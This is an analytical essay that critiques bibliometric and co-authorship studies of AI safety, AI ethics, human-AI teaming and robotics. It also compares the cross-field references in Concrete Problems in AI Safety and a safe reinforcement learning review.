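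Roytburg and Miller scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers together. They then dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 of the 20,690 authors. Of these, 1,233 are safety authors, 1,003 are ethics authors and 2,328 (51%) are mixed. Among the authors they dropped, only 9% are mixed.

Much of that jump is expected by chance, because each additional paper is another chance to match a term from the other list. If every author had two papers, drawn at random from the collection, about 20% would have two safety papers and 21% two ethics papers, so 41% would have a pure label. The real figure is 49%, even though many of these authors have more than two papers, which makes a pure label less likely by chance, so authors do specialise. But "mixed" covers everyone from a person whose papers are split equally between the two fields to a safety researcher with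 nine safety papers and one on privacy.

### What goes into the 83.1%

Roytburg and Miller report a homophily of 83.1% for the co-author network, which they interpret as the share of collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". They also report 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure looks odd because it is higher than both.

A network with only two groups produces this pattern. For example, if 469 of 1,000 links join two safety authors, 362 join two ethics authors and 169 cross between the groups, the safety figure is 469 / (469 + 169) = 73.5% and the ethics figure is 362 / (362 + 169) = 68.2%. The overall figure is higher, at 831 / 1,000 = 83.1%, because each crossing link counts against both groups but only once in the total. The same arithmetic reproduces, to within rounding, every homophily result they report, including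 those for networks with the best-connected authors removed. This match would be very unlikely if mixed authors had been counted as a third group.

Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they handled the 2,328 mixed authors, but if they applied the labels as they describe them, they can't have left these authors out. If a person with only safety papers and a person with only ethics papers write a paper together, that paper belongs to both of them, so at least one becomes mixed. A network of pure authors would therefore have no links between the groups, and its homophily would be 100%. Each of the 169 crossing links must involve at least one mixed author. Roytburg and Miller most likely put each mixed author on one side, perhaps the side with more of that author's keyword matches.

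If so, the 83.1% can include work by people active in both fields. A researcher with six safety matches and five ethics matches would count as a safety author, and all her work with other safety authors would count as within-group. By the study's labels, half the people in the network have worked in both fields.

The co-authorship links and the author labels also come from the same papers, which raises homophily even when subject has no influence on who works with whom. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, and each author has three papers and takes the majority label. Two authors will then have the same label 62.5% of the time if they share one paper, and 75% if they share two. Roytburg and Miller's shuffle test moves labels from author to author, which breaks the connection between an author's label and papers, so its baseline should be only about 50%.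 Shuffling labels among papers and then recalculating each author's label would give a fairer baseline. The observed 83.1% would probably still exceed it, but by less.

They also built a network of papers, linking any two that share an author. Its homophily is 71.2%, and more than half of the links from safety papers lead to ethics papers. The contrast between the two networks is clearer in the ratio of observed to expected links than in the raw percentages. Links between the groups occur at about 0.34 times the rate expected if people ignored field in the author network, and about 0.60 times in the paper network. Both networks come from the same 6,442 papers.

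Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to a small number of authors who publish in both fields. The paper network amplifies their effect because it links papers that share an author, so someone with 20 papers creates 190 links and someone with two creates one. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the network, homophily among the remaining authors rose to 90.7%, which fits their explanation.

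### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

Most safety authors have never written with an ethics author, but a chain of co-authors may connect them. For example, A and C are connected if both have written with B. Roytburg and Miller looked at the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors and counted how many pass through the authors with the most co-authorship links. The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, are on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5%, about 228 people, are on 88.1%. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the underlying table is about authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile and depends on a few individuals.

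They compared these figures with their two null models, shuffled labels and rewired links.

| Authors removed | Top 1%, real network | Top 1%, labels shuffled | Top 1%, links rewired | Top 5%, real network | Top 5%, labels shuffled | Top 5%, links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 13.2% | 14.1% | 3.6% | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
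| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

With shuffled labels, a chain from a "safety" author to an "ethics" author connects two people picked at random, and the top 1% of authors are already on 52.9% of those chains. Only about five of the 58 percentage points are therefore related to the two fields. For the top 5% of authors, the difference is less than two points. Roytburg and Miller's tests suggest that these small differences are not due to chance. Most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few well-connected people link many of the others, whatever their field.

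The evidence for fragility is weaker still. Roytburg and Miller report that the share of the top 1% falls to zero once they remove 100 authors, and that connectivity decays far faster than in the null models. But the share also falls to zero in both null models, probably because the 100 authors removed include the 46 or so in the top 1%, and a removed author can't be on a chain. (The 13.2% that remains after 50 removals does not quite fit this explanation, so the ranking may have worked slightly differently.) For the top 5%, removing 200 authors lowers the real share by 37 points, the shuffled share by 39 and the rewired share by 59, so the real network loses its concentration more slowly than either null model. These shares also do not show whether safety and ethics authors remain connected, because a chain that no longer passes through the top authors may pass through someone else or may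 have disappeared.

### Five steps apart

The preprint has an appendix that reports how many pairs of authors a chain of a given length can connect.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

In the main text, Roytburg and Miller compare the 16.9% with the 21.5% they would expect with shuffled labels, and take the gap as confirmation of a schism. But within both five and seven steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a safety author than to reach another ethics author. Ethics authors are poorly connected to everyone, including each other, so a low figure for mixed pairs isn't by itself a sign of a barrier between the fields. At seven steps, mixed pairs differ from the average of the other two groups by one percentage point,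 which is not statistically significant. The clearest sign of separation is at three steps, where mixed pairs are the least connected, though fewer than one pair in twenty connects in any group.

The 21.5% is hard to explain if every author belonged to one of the two groups. Shuffling the labels would then give the average over all pairs, which is a weighted average of 23.6%, 15.0% and 16.9%. With 55% safety authors, that average is about 18.5%. It reaches 21.5% only if more than 80% of the authors are safety authors, which is implausible given the counts above. More likely, the mixed authors formed a separate group here and are better connected than the others because they have more papers. In that case, part of the gap between 16.9% and 21.5% arises because pure authors have published less. It would also mean that the homophily calculation put the mixed authors on one side, while this one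 left them outside both groups.

Roytburg and Miller published the final version in July 2026, in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's second conference. The main results are the same. Roytburg and Miller don't explain in either version how they counted the mixed authors in the homophily figure, but the new version links to the code and data, which may show how. It omits the appendices with the keyword lists, the counts by venue and the table of chains. The 16.9% and the 21.5% are still in the text, but the 15.0% for ethics authors is gone, so someone who reads only the published version can't see that ethics authors are even less connected to each other.

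### Why the network contains so little robotics

None of the twelve venues is a robotics or control venue, so the collection excludes papers from the International Conference on Robotics and Automation, the Human-Robot Interaction conference, and the control conferences and journals. It could still include safe reinforcement learning papers published at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

The keywords make that unlikely. Roytburg and Miller report that they drew their safety terms from surveys built around the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, which include safe exploration. Of those five, only reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift appear in the printed list. It omits "safe exploration" and "safe reinforcement learning", and has no terms for constraints or costs. However, the list has 81 safety terms while the text gives 114, so the missing phrases could be among the 33 not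 shown.

A few of the printed search terms, including "safety filters", "formal verification" and "autonomous systems", would admit some control research. Suppose two NeurIPS papers each describe a legged robot that learns to walk without falling. If one abstract mentions "formal verification" and the other mentions only a "cost constraint", the search finds only the first. The language model then classifies that paper. It could easily reject a paper about a walking robot, because Roytburg and Miller instructed it to reject papers that merely apply AI to another domain, and their example of an acceptable safety paper is one on making language models less likely to generate harmful content.

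The labels would also misdescribe some of the roboticists who were included. "Human feedback" is a safety term and "human-in-the-loop" is an ethics term, so someone who teaches a robot arm from human corrections might use both in one abstract and be labeled a mixed author without having written anything about ethics. The 83.1% is therefore a poor guide to how separate alignment and robotics are, and could be too high or too low. A study of those two fields would need robotics and control venues, and would do better to label papers by venue than by these lists.

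### Judging engagement by reading the papers

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, examines the same two fields but does not analyze authorship. Its dataset of 3,555 papers includes the AIES and FAccT proceedings since 2018 for ethics. For safety, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh combined the 383 papers from their earlier review with about 1,400 from the websites of 35 laboratories and some individual researchers.

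A language model read each paper in full, except for 19 with no available text, and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh treat scores below 3 as low, and the 95.4% of papers that are low on both count as disengaged. Of the other 163 papers, 72 combine the fields' concerns without discussing the other field's positions, 32 attack those positions, and 59 discuss the other field constructively and combine its concerns with their own.

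Engagement is scored strictly. A paper that borrows a topic or method from the other field scores 1 unless it discusses the field itself, and a paper that cites the other field in passing scores 2. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field at least once, but the great majority of these still count as disengaged. The 95.4% figure is therefore compatible with a fair number of citations between the fields.

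The disengagement scores also have no baseline. Most technical papers, such as one on a better way to detect outliers, have little reason to discuss the views of AI ethicists. Researchers in two friendly specialisms within machine learning might score nearly as high. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions, but the scores can't distinguish refusal from having no occasion to raise the subject.

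Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves. Their agreement was modest at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures don't come from an independent check. Errors would hardly affect the main result. If 2% of the papers the model scored as disengaged belonged in the rarer groups, about 67 papers would move, and the disengaged share would drop only to 93.5%. The size of the rarer groups is less certain, because the same error would increase their total by 40%.

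AI safety and AI ethics papers discuss each other mostly over questions of values. Learning rewards and preferences is a topic in 25% of the papers that discuss the other field constructively and 38% of those that attack it, compared with 10% of the papers that don't engage with it. None of the 91 papers that engage with the other field deals with robustness to attacks or unusual inputs, which 20% of the disengaged papers cover. CSET's map also placed reward learning among the robotics papers. If alignment and robotics follow the same pattern, most of their direct discussion would be about learning what people want, and little about proving that a machine stays within its limits.

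### Text similarity year by year

Roytburg and Miller counted the papers for each year, from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, but calculated homophily only for the whole period. The only evidence on change over time is a plot in an appendix to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh turned each title and abstract into a vector and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. For each year, they averaged the similarity over all pairs of one ethics paper and one safety paper. They also compared each paper with the average vector of the other field's whole collection.

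AI safety and AI ethics papers grow more similar over the years, and safety papers move towards the ethics average more than the reverse. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh suggest that the fields may be converging in meaning, but warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

This trend could also arise if both fields took up the same new subject. Suppose three numbers describe how much a paper concerns fairness, the control of agents, and language models. An early ethics paper might be (1, 0, 0) and an early safety paper (0, 1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0. If both fields then start studying language models, later papers might be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The similarity rises to 0.5, even though neither paper covers the other field's original subject.

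The safety collection's sources also change over time. The papers from the earlier review, many of them engineering work on reinforcement learning and noisy data, stop in November 2023. Any later papers come from the chosen laboratories and individuals, several of which work mainly on language models. A rise after 2023 could partly reflect this change. The plot is therefore reasonable evidence that the two sets of abstracts have become more alike, but weak evidence that either field has paid more attention to the other.

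The same method could produce a first estimate for robotics from existing data. Princeton's Safe Robotics Lab is one of the 35 laboratories, and the safety collection includes papers from a major robotics conference, the International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh labelled every paper with the risks and remedies it covers and published the data.

| Closer to safe reinforcement learning and robotics | Times applied | Closer to alignment | Times applied |
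|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe exploration of states and actions | 138 | Learning rewards that reflect human values | 122 |
| Constrained and risk-averse reinforcement learning | 97 | Normative work on value alignment and corrigibility | 81 |
| Collaborative robotics | 25 | Training with human or AI feedback | 78 |

Splitting the collection along these lines, plotting the similarity of the two halves by year, and counting the papers with labels from both columns is possible, but would probably make the fields look closer than they are. The collection includes robotics papers only if they were already about AI safety, and excludes those tied to a single application.

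A better test would take robotics and control papers from their own conferences and add ordinary machine-learning papers as a third group. Suppose, using invented figures, that the similarity between alignment and robotics rises from 0.30 to 0.40 over six years. If the similarity of each to ordinary machine learning also rises by 0.10, the likely cause is a change in style or subject shared by all three fields. If those two similarities stay flat, the change is specific to alignment and robotics. Comparing papers with the average for their own year, rather than for the whole period, would also keep the recent boom in language-model papers from dominating the comparison.

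The engagement scores are also worth adapting. Researchers could replace the descriptions of AI ethics and AI safety in the published instructions with descriptions of alignment and control-theoretic safety, then have people check a sample. The rule that a shared topic does not count as engagement would be especially useful. A paper on training a robot from human feedback would score 1 unless it discussed alignment research itself, whereas a keyword map would place it beside the alignment papers.

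## Co-authorship within alignment and within human-AI teaming

A finding that alignment researchers rarely write papers with roboticists would be hard to interpret without knowing how often two alignment groups, or two robotics laboratories, write together. Researchers have mapped co-author networks for AI safety and for human-AI teaming, a field close to human-robot interaction. The AI safety network looks well connected and the human-AI teaming network badly fragmented, but much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their papers.

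### A canon of 200 papers

*What holds AI safety together?*, a LessWrong post by social science doctoral students including Anna Thieser, uses a hand-compiled collection of 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The collection was meant to capture what practitioners regard as the canon of AI safety. The students started from landmark papers and added others that they found on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then compared the collection with four reading lists: LessWrong's best posts on AI safety, the recommended materials of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Boaz Barak's Harvard syllabus, and the references in Dan Hendrycks' textbook.

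The post links to the full list of papers but doesn't sort them by subject, so it gives no count for robotics or safe reinforcement learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which covers safe exploration, is in the canon. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's list is the most likely source of other robotics papers, because people there work on how robots learn what humans want. None of the other sources specialises in robotics or control. A roboticist who co-wrote a canonical paper would appear without most of her robotics co-authors, so the network can't show how far alignment is from robotics.

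More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected group, in which a chain of co-authors joins any two people. Long author lists partly explain this, because the canon has about nine distinct authors per paper and each paper links all of its authors to one another. Newman notes in *Who is the best connected scientist?* that some co-authors in very large collaborations have never met. The selection method also contributes, because searching for prominent researchers tends to add papers that share an author with papers already in the collection.

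### What an assortativity of 0.087 means

Assortativity measures how much more often links join members of the same group than chance would predict. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines it as:

r = (observed share of links within groups − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

In a co-author network, the share of within-group links expected by chance is the sum of the squares of each group's share of link ends. The coefficient is 0 when people mix at random and 1 when every link stays within a group. Newman calculates 0.586 for American college football, where teams mostly play others in their own conference. The counts behind Roytburg and Miller's 83.1% figure for safety and ethics authors give a coefficient of about 0.66.

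Thieser's team report an assortativity of 0.087 for their network of institutions. They don't name the groups, but they discuss links within and between types of institution, so the groups are presumably universities, companies and non-profits. If universities had 60% of the link ends, companies 30% and non-profits 10% (invented shares), 46% of links would fall within a type by chance. The reported assortativity would raise this to only 51%.

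The team takes the low figure as support for the idea that collaboration across institutions holds AI safety together. But the network links institutions only when they co-author a paper, so the coefficient omits the field's most inward-looking work, papers written within a single institution. If Anthropic's staff wrote 20 papers entirely among themselves, those papers would make Anthropic's dot larger but add no links.

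### Universities, companies and the people between them

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind are the three institutions with the most papers in the canon, but elite universities rank far above them on eigenvector centrality, which is high when an institution's partners are themselves well connected. Thieser's team conclude that the company laboratories are comparatively insular.

They also find that a small group of people with several affiliations, mostly researchers who moved mid-career, connects the network. These people make up less than 10% of the authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest paths between other people.

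Part of this result is automatic. Ten percent of the 1,815 authors is about 180 people, who could make up 60% of a group of at most 300, but a quarter of all authors would be about 450. The figures are consistent if most authors have a betweenness of zero, as everyone with only one paper in the canon does. That person's co-authors are already linked to one another, so no shortest path needs to pass through them. Everyone above the threshold must therefore have at least two papers, as must anyone who changed affiliation between papers. A fairer test would compare people who moved with other authors who have at least two papers.

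Most of the corrections proposed in comments on the post concern its list of papers. One commenter considers 200 papers too few and names fellowship programmes and research groups whose own lists would bring the total to perhaps 400 or 500. The largest of them, MATS, has contributed to about 185 papers. Fellowship programmes use mentors from other institutions, and fellows may give their university as their affiliation, so universities could look more central than they are. Thieser's team accept this possibility and say they will check it.

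Another commenter, josh l, recommends adding a citation network and says the post should state its selection rule, because the rule shapes the conclusions. He notes that *Concrete Problems* alone has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. Thieser replies that her team considered citations but could not find a convincing way to adjust for the age of papers in a field of posts and preprints, and that a citation can express either agreement or criticism. Her team plans to add a comparison field, which is needed to tell whether the network is unusual. The options they mention are AI capabilities research, another area of computer science, and blockchain mechanism design.

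### The human-AI teaming network

In *Networks of the Future*, a manuscript submitted to a psychology journal, Zhou and Karaman (2025) studied research on people who work with AI systems as teammates. They searched Scopus for variants of "human-AI teaming" and kept 966 publications from 2003 to 2025, by 2,860 authors.

Human-AI teaming and human-robot interaction both study how people and machines coordinate, and they overlap when the teammate is a robot. But the teammate can also be software, and Zhou and Karaman treat human-AI teaming as part of psychology with contributions from computer science. Their search could easily miss a study of a factory worker and a robot arm that uses the term "human-robot collaboration". Their network is therefore a rough stand-in for human-robot interaction and a poor one for robotics safety.

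Only 540 authors (19%) belong to the largest connected group. The other 2,320 are in 474 separate groups, averaging about five members each. An average paper has four authors, so many of these groups probably come from one or two papers. The average author has 1.4 papers in the collection, and a person with one paper can't connect two teams.

Zhou and Karaman compare the 19% with Newman's late-1990s figures of 92.6% in biomedicine and 57.2% in computer science, and call their field uniquely fragmented among established fields. The comparison is uneven because Newman used whole databases, so an author's papers on any subject could connect her to others. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (Börner, Scrivner and colleagues, 2020) provides a closer comparison. It applies the same method to two sets of papers from 1998 to 2017, one with "artificial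 intelligence" as an author keyword and the other with "robotics".

| Field | How the researchers chose papers | Authors | Share in largest connected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | Whole database, 1995–1999 | 1,520,251 | 92.6% |
| Computer science | Whole preprint database, 1995–1999 | 11,994 | 57.2% |
| Robotics | One keyword, 1998–2017 | 30,784 | 60% |
| Artificial intelligence | One keyword, 1998–2017 | 17,316 | 11% |
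| Human-AI teaming | Variants of one phrase, 2003–2025 | 2,860 | 19% |
| AI safety | By hand, 2015–2025 | 1,815 | Over 95% |

On this measure, artificial intelligence is more fragmented than human-AI teaming. That can't be true of AI research as a whole, since most AI researchers have no reason to list "artificial intelligence" as a keyword on all their papers. In Börner and colleagues' data, 7.7% of robotics authors have more than three papers, compared with 2.5% of AI authors. This probably explains much of the difference between 60% and 11%.

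### The figure of 967

Zhou and Karaman report in their abstract that collaborations are 967 times more likely within the same institution. The figure comes from a statistical model of the 2025 papers alone, which estimates how two authors' characteristics change the odds that they have written together.

If two people at different institutions have odds of 1 to 200 of collaborating, the probability that they collaborate is about 0.5%. Multiplying the odds by 967 gives 967 to 200, a probability of 83%, which is about 167 times higher, not 967 times.

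A very high ratio can also occur when researchers collaborate a lot outside their institutions. In an invented field of 1,001 people, a researcher has four colleagues at her institution and 996 elsewhere, and she has written with three people from each group. Her odds of co-authorship are 3 to 1 inside her institution and 3 to 993 outside it, so the ratio is 993, although half of her co-authors work elsewhere. The ratio is this high mainly because she has few colleagues and the field is large.

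In the 2022 model, by contrast, authors at the same institution had 72% lower odds of collaborating than authors at different ones. Zhou and Karaman interpret the change as a shift towards institutional silos. A reversal that large within three years is hard to believe, and the 2022 estimate is only just statistically significant. The 2022 coefficients for sharing an institution and sharing a subject are −1.27 and +1.27, with identical standard errors of 0.64. Perhaps the model could hardly distinguish the two characteristics that year, or the table contains an error.

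### Did the field become more fragmented?

Zhou and Karaman's other evidence for growing fragmentation is a comparison of the networks for the same two years.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 442 | 779 |
| Separate groups | 94 | 159 |
| Authors in the largest group | 29 (6.6%) | 34 (4.4%) |
| Average co-authors per person | 5.01 | 5.75 |
| Share of possible links that exist | 1.1% | 0.7% |

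The share of possible co-author links that exist falls whenever a field's membership grows faster than the average member's number of co-authors. Someone with five co-authors in a field of 400 has written with 1.25% of it, but with only 0.6% once the field has 800 members. The average group grew slightly, from 4.7 to 4.9 authors, and the share of people who wrote alone fell from 3.4% to 2.6%. The remaining measure is the size of the largest group, which had only about 30 people in either year, so one paper joining two teams could have reversed the trend. The data show that the field grew by adding small teams, but they are weak evidence that it fragmented.

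### Co-authorship in robotics

There appears to be no co-authorship or citation study of robotics safety as a whole. The closest is *Collision-Free Robotic Manipulation* (Martínez-Peral, Ferez-Rubio and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 169 articles on moving robot arms without collisions. Reinforcement learning and the safety of robots that work beside people both appear in its research clusters. This gives some support to the idea that learning methods have an established place in robotics safety, but 169 articles on one task are weak evidence about the rest of the field.

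Co-authorship in human-robot interaction is better documented. In the first five years of the field's main conference (2006 to 2010), 72% of full papers had authors from only one organisation, and only 6% had authors from more than one country. By contrast, *A Bibliometric Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction Behaviour Research* (Lian, McKendrick and colleagues, 2026) describes strong collaboration across regions and institutions in 2,464 papers on robot behaviour from 2005 to 2025. Collaboration may have increased since 2010, or the difference may come from the wider set of journals and conferences. *Social Robots* (2026) maps collaboration and citation among 14,693 authors, but it covers social robots in general rather than safety.

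RoboPaper Atlas' *How the co-author network works* describes a network for robotics as a whole, built from 13 robotics journals and conferences that do not include the Human-Robot Interaction conference. The network links two people only if they have written at least two papers together. Of its 23,806 authors, 22,043 (93%) are in one connected group, but the Atlas divides the authors into 93 communities, most of them centred on particular laboratories. It reports a modularity of 0.94, which means that far more links stay within communities than if the links were randomly rewired.

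That figure somewhat overstates the divisions because the Atlas calculated it only for pairs with at least five joint papers, which excludes many of the occasional collaborations that connect laboratories. Still, the map shows that most roboticists work mainly with their own group.

### Why the two networks can't be compared directly

The 95% for AI safety and the 19% for human-AI teaming don't show that alignment is five times as cohesive, because the AI safety collection contains famous papers with long author lists, while the teaming collection contains every paper in a database that uses a certain phrase. The mixing measures also differ. The assortativity of 0.087 concerns types of institution and ignores in-house papers, while the ratio of 967 concerns pairs of individuals and depends heavily on in-house papers, so the same alignment network could produce both numbers.

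Both collections also leave out most of what their authors have written. Kossinets (2008) tested the consequences in *Effects of missing data in social networks* by deleting papers from a large network of physicists. The deletions made the network look more tightly clustered than it was and exaggerated the tendency of well-connected people to work with each other. Two authors who wrote together on another subject can appear unconnected, so a narrow collection may also split a community that a wider one would show as connected.

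The same problems would affect any figure for the distance between alignment and robotics. In the Atlas, only 2.2% of randomly chosen pairs from the connected group are within three steps of each other. In Roytburg and Miller's network, the figure for pairs of one safety author and one ethics author was 1.8%. The two networks follow different rules, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But finding that only 2% of alignment-robotics pairs are within three steps would not be enough to show a barrier without a comparison, under the same rules, to pairs of roboticists.

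## Reference lists of surveys on each side

Co-authorship data don't show what researchers read, and reference lists are the most direct record of it. Surveys are a good place to start because their authors must decide what belongs to their field and which neighbouring fields to mention. Two long lists, one from each side, are enough for a first look. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a preprint by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), has 170 references, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), has 331. The review first appeared as a preprint in May 2022, but the version counted here is later, since it mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. It cites nothing published after 2022.

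### The counting rule

Counting references between fields requires a rule for assigning each work to a field. The rule used here has four subject labels and one label for publication type.

| Label | What counts | Example from the two lists |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Making AI systems pursue what people intend, keeping them open to correction, or the risks of advanced AI | *AI safety via debate* |
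| Safe reinforcement learning | Limiting risk, harm or worst-case results while an agent learns or chooses actions | García and Fernández's 2015 survey |
| Control | Proving or enforcing that a physical system stays stable or inside safe states, and the standard methods for doing so | Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry on reachability |
| Human-robot interaction | People and robots working together, or machines learning from people's demonstrations or feedback | Thomaz and Breazeal on human teachers |
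| Forum writing | Posts about AI safety on forums or personal blogs, in addition to the subject label | Paul Christiano's blog *AI Control* |

A work that fits several subjects counts under the one listed highest in the table. For example, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine and a person pursue the person's goal together, counts as alignment although it also fits human-robot interaction. The labels are based mostly on titles, and on the survey's description of a work where it gives one.

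This is a small sample made by hand. Another reader applying the same rule would probably classify a few works differently, so the comparison below also gives results under stricter and looser versions of the rule.

### Safe exploration and control in an alignment agenda

Of the 170 references in *Concrete Problems*, 17 (10%) are to work from the other side, ten on safe reinforcement learning and seven on control. Another five are on machines that learn from people, including Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning. About 30 are on alignment or long-term AI risk. Most of the rest are on machine learning and statistics.

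The 170 references in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* include two open letters, two talks and a recording of a *Super Mario World* game, although *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the original as a survey of 170 papers.

The 17 crossings are spread over four parts of the text:

| Part of *Concrete Problems* | Works from safe reinforcement learning and control | How the text treats them |
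|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Two on reachability, two on robust decision-making | Compared in passing with the approach proposed there |
| Safe exploration | Seven on safe reinforcement learning, two on control | Most discussed; the two on control only named |
| Changed conditions | One more on robust decision-making, and the two on reachability again | Explained briefly as ways to act cautiously when uncertain |
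| Related efforts | Three on formally verified aircraft and traffic control | Described in one short paragraph |

Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration "arguably the most studied of the problems we discuss". They sort its literature into approaches, such as penalising variable results, learning from demonstrations, and letting an agent explore freely only where even its worst action is recoverable. A small drone high above the ground can experiment, for example, because a person or another program has time to rescue it. They also explain reachability analysis, in which the system improves its performance only while a known cautious policy can still return it to a safe region. These passages explain the other field's methods as well as citing them.

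The count of ten probably understates how much safe reinforcement learning research Amodei and colleagues had in mind. They point readers to two existing reviews, by García and Fernández and by Pecka and Svoboda, and say that they therefore won't review the literature extensively. Those two references take the place of many individual citations. Reference counts have this weakness in general, because the better a neighbouring field's surveys are, the fewer of its papers an outsider needs to cite.

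Ideas from control also appear without citations, so a count of references would miss them. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot helicopter programmed to override its learned policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. A control engineer would call this a simple safety filter. A few paragraphs later they suggest restricting exploration to actions from which a trusted policy could recover, again without a citation, although the reachability papers they cite elsewhere contain nearly the same idea.

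The section on safe exploration cites two control works. One is a book on H-infinity control, a method for designing controllers that withstand the worst disturbances. The other is a paper on verifying that a noisy system stays within a region. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, wrote that paper with the roboticist Russ Tedrake. So one of the seven control references is a self-citation, and it is on the list because Steinhardt had worked in control.

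In the section on related efforts, Amodei and colleagues also offer an explanation for the distance between the fields. They call the formal verification of an aircraft collision avoidance system "impressive and successful", but add that researchers in that community had not done much on modern machine learning, where formal verification is often not feasible. They make much the same criticism of the futurists, among them Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They therefore placed themselves between the two communities and closest to machine learning, but their paper later appeared among the futurists in CSET's citation map.

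Three references count as forum writing. Two are by co-authors, Christiano's blog *AI Control* and a blog post by Steinhardt, and Amodei and colleagues say that these inspired parts of the agenda. The third, Stuart Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed* (2012), appears to be a LessWrong post, but its entry gives no venue or URL. The discussion of learning from sparse rewards also draws heavily on one of Christiano's essays. A footnote identifies the essay, but the reference list includes only the blog as a whole.

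### Alignment in a safe reinforcement learning review

In the other direction, seven of the 331 references in Gu and colleagues' review (2.1%) are to alignment, and none is to forum writing.

| Alignment work | What Gu and colleagues cite it for |
|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | The statement that safety in reinforcement learning is an unsolved problem of AI safety |
| *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (2016) | A definition of safety, and learning what a user wants |
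| *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) | An example of a benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods |
| *AI safety via debate* (2018) | The same definition of safety |
| *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) | The same definition of safety |
| *Multi-principal assistance games* (2020) | The risk that people mislead a system that learns from them |
| *Unsolved problems in ML safety* (2021) | Attacks on agents, and open problems in robustness |

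Six of the seven appear in the introduction, mostly to support a single sentence. Gu and colleagues open with five definitions of safety. One requires an agent never to reach states that people have labelled unsafe, and another requires it to be able to return to any state it has visited. The fourth comes from alignment and calls agents safe if "they act, reason, and generalize obeying human desires". They cite three alignment works for it but don't discuss any of them there.

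The definition also has little effect on the mathematics that follows. The review uses the standard constrained Markov decision process, which in symbols is:

maximise J(π) over policies π, subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ bᵢ for every constraint i

Here J(π) is the total reward expected from policy π, Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of the i-th cost, and bᵢ is the limit on that cost. For a delivery robot, the reward might come from parcels delivered, C₁ might be the expected number of collisions, and b₁ might be close to zero. Someone must choose the costs and limits before an algorithm can solve the problem. A robot that knocks over vases is safe by this standard if nobody included a cost for doing so, and *Concrete Problems* uses almost the same example to introduce negative side effects.

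Gu and colleagues return to this gap near the end, under the heading "Human-Compatible Safe Reinforcement Learning". They observe that safe reinforcement learning relies on people to state the safety objectives, and that researchers usually assume people do so honestly. They cite *Multi-principal assistance games* for the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to make racist remarks. They also ask how an agent should balance several people's preferences, and note that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning covers only one person and one machine. Two of their five suggestions for future research are learning safe behaviour from human feedback, "like ChatGPT", and learning from interaction with non-experts.

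These passages do discuss an alignment problem, though briefly. They present alignment as a future challenge, whereas Amodei and colleagues used safe reinforcement learning as a source of existing methods.

The seven works come from a narrow part of the alignment literature. They fall into three groups that share authors:

- Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano co-wrote both *Concrete Problems* and *AI safety via debate*, and Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved problems in ML safety*.
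- Jan Leike and several colleagues at DeepMind wrote both the gridworlds paper and the one on reward modelling.
- Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell co-wrote both papers on machines that assist people.

These references include nothing by Bostrom, Yudkowsky or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They also omit Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), although the heading uses its title phrase. A safe reinforcement learning researcher who read all of them would find the alignment research closest to machine learning but none of the theoretical work that makes up much of the Alignment Forum.

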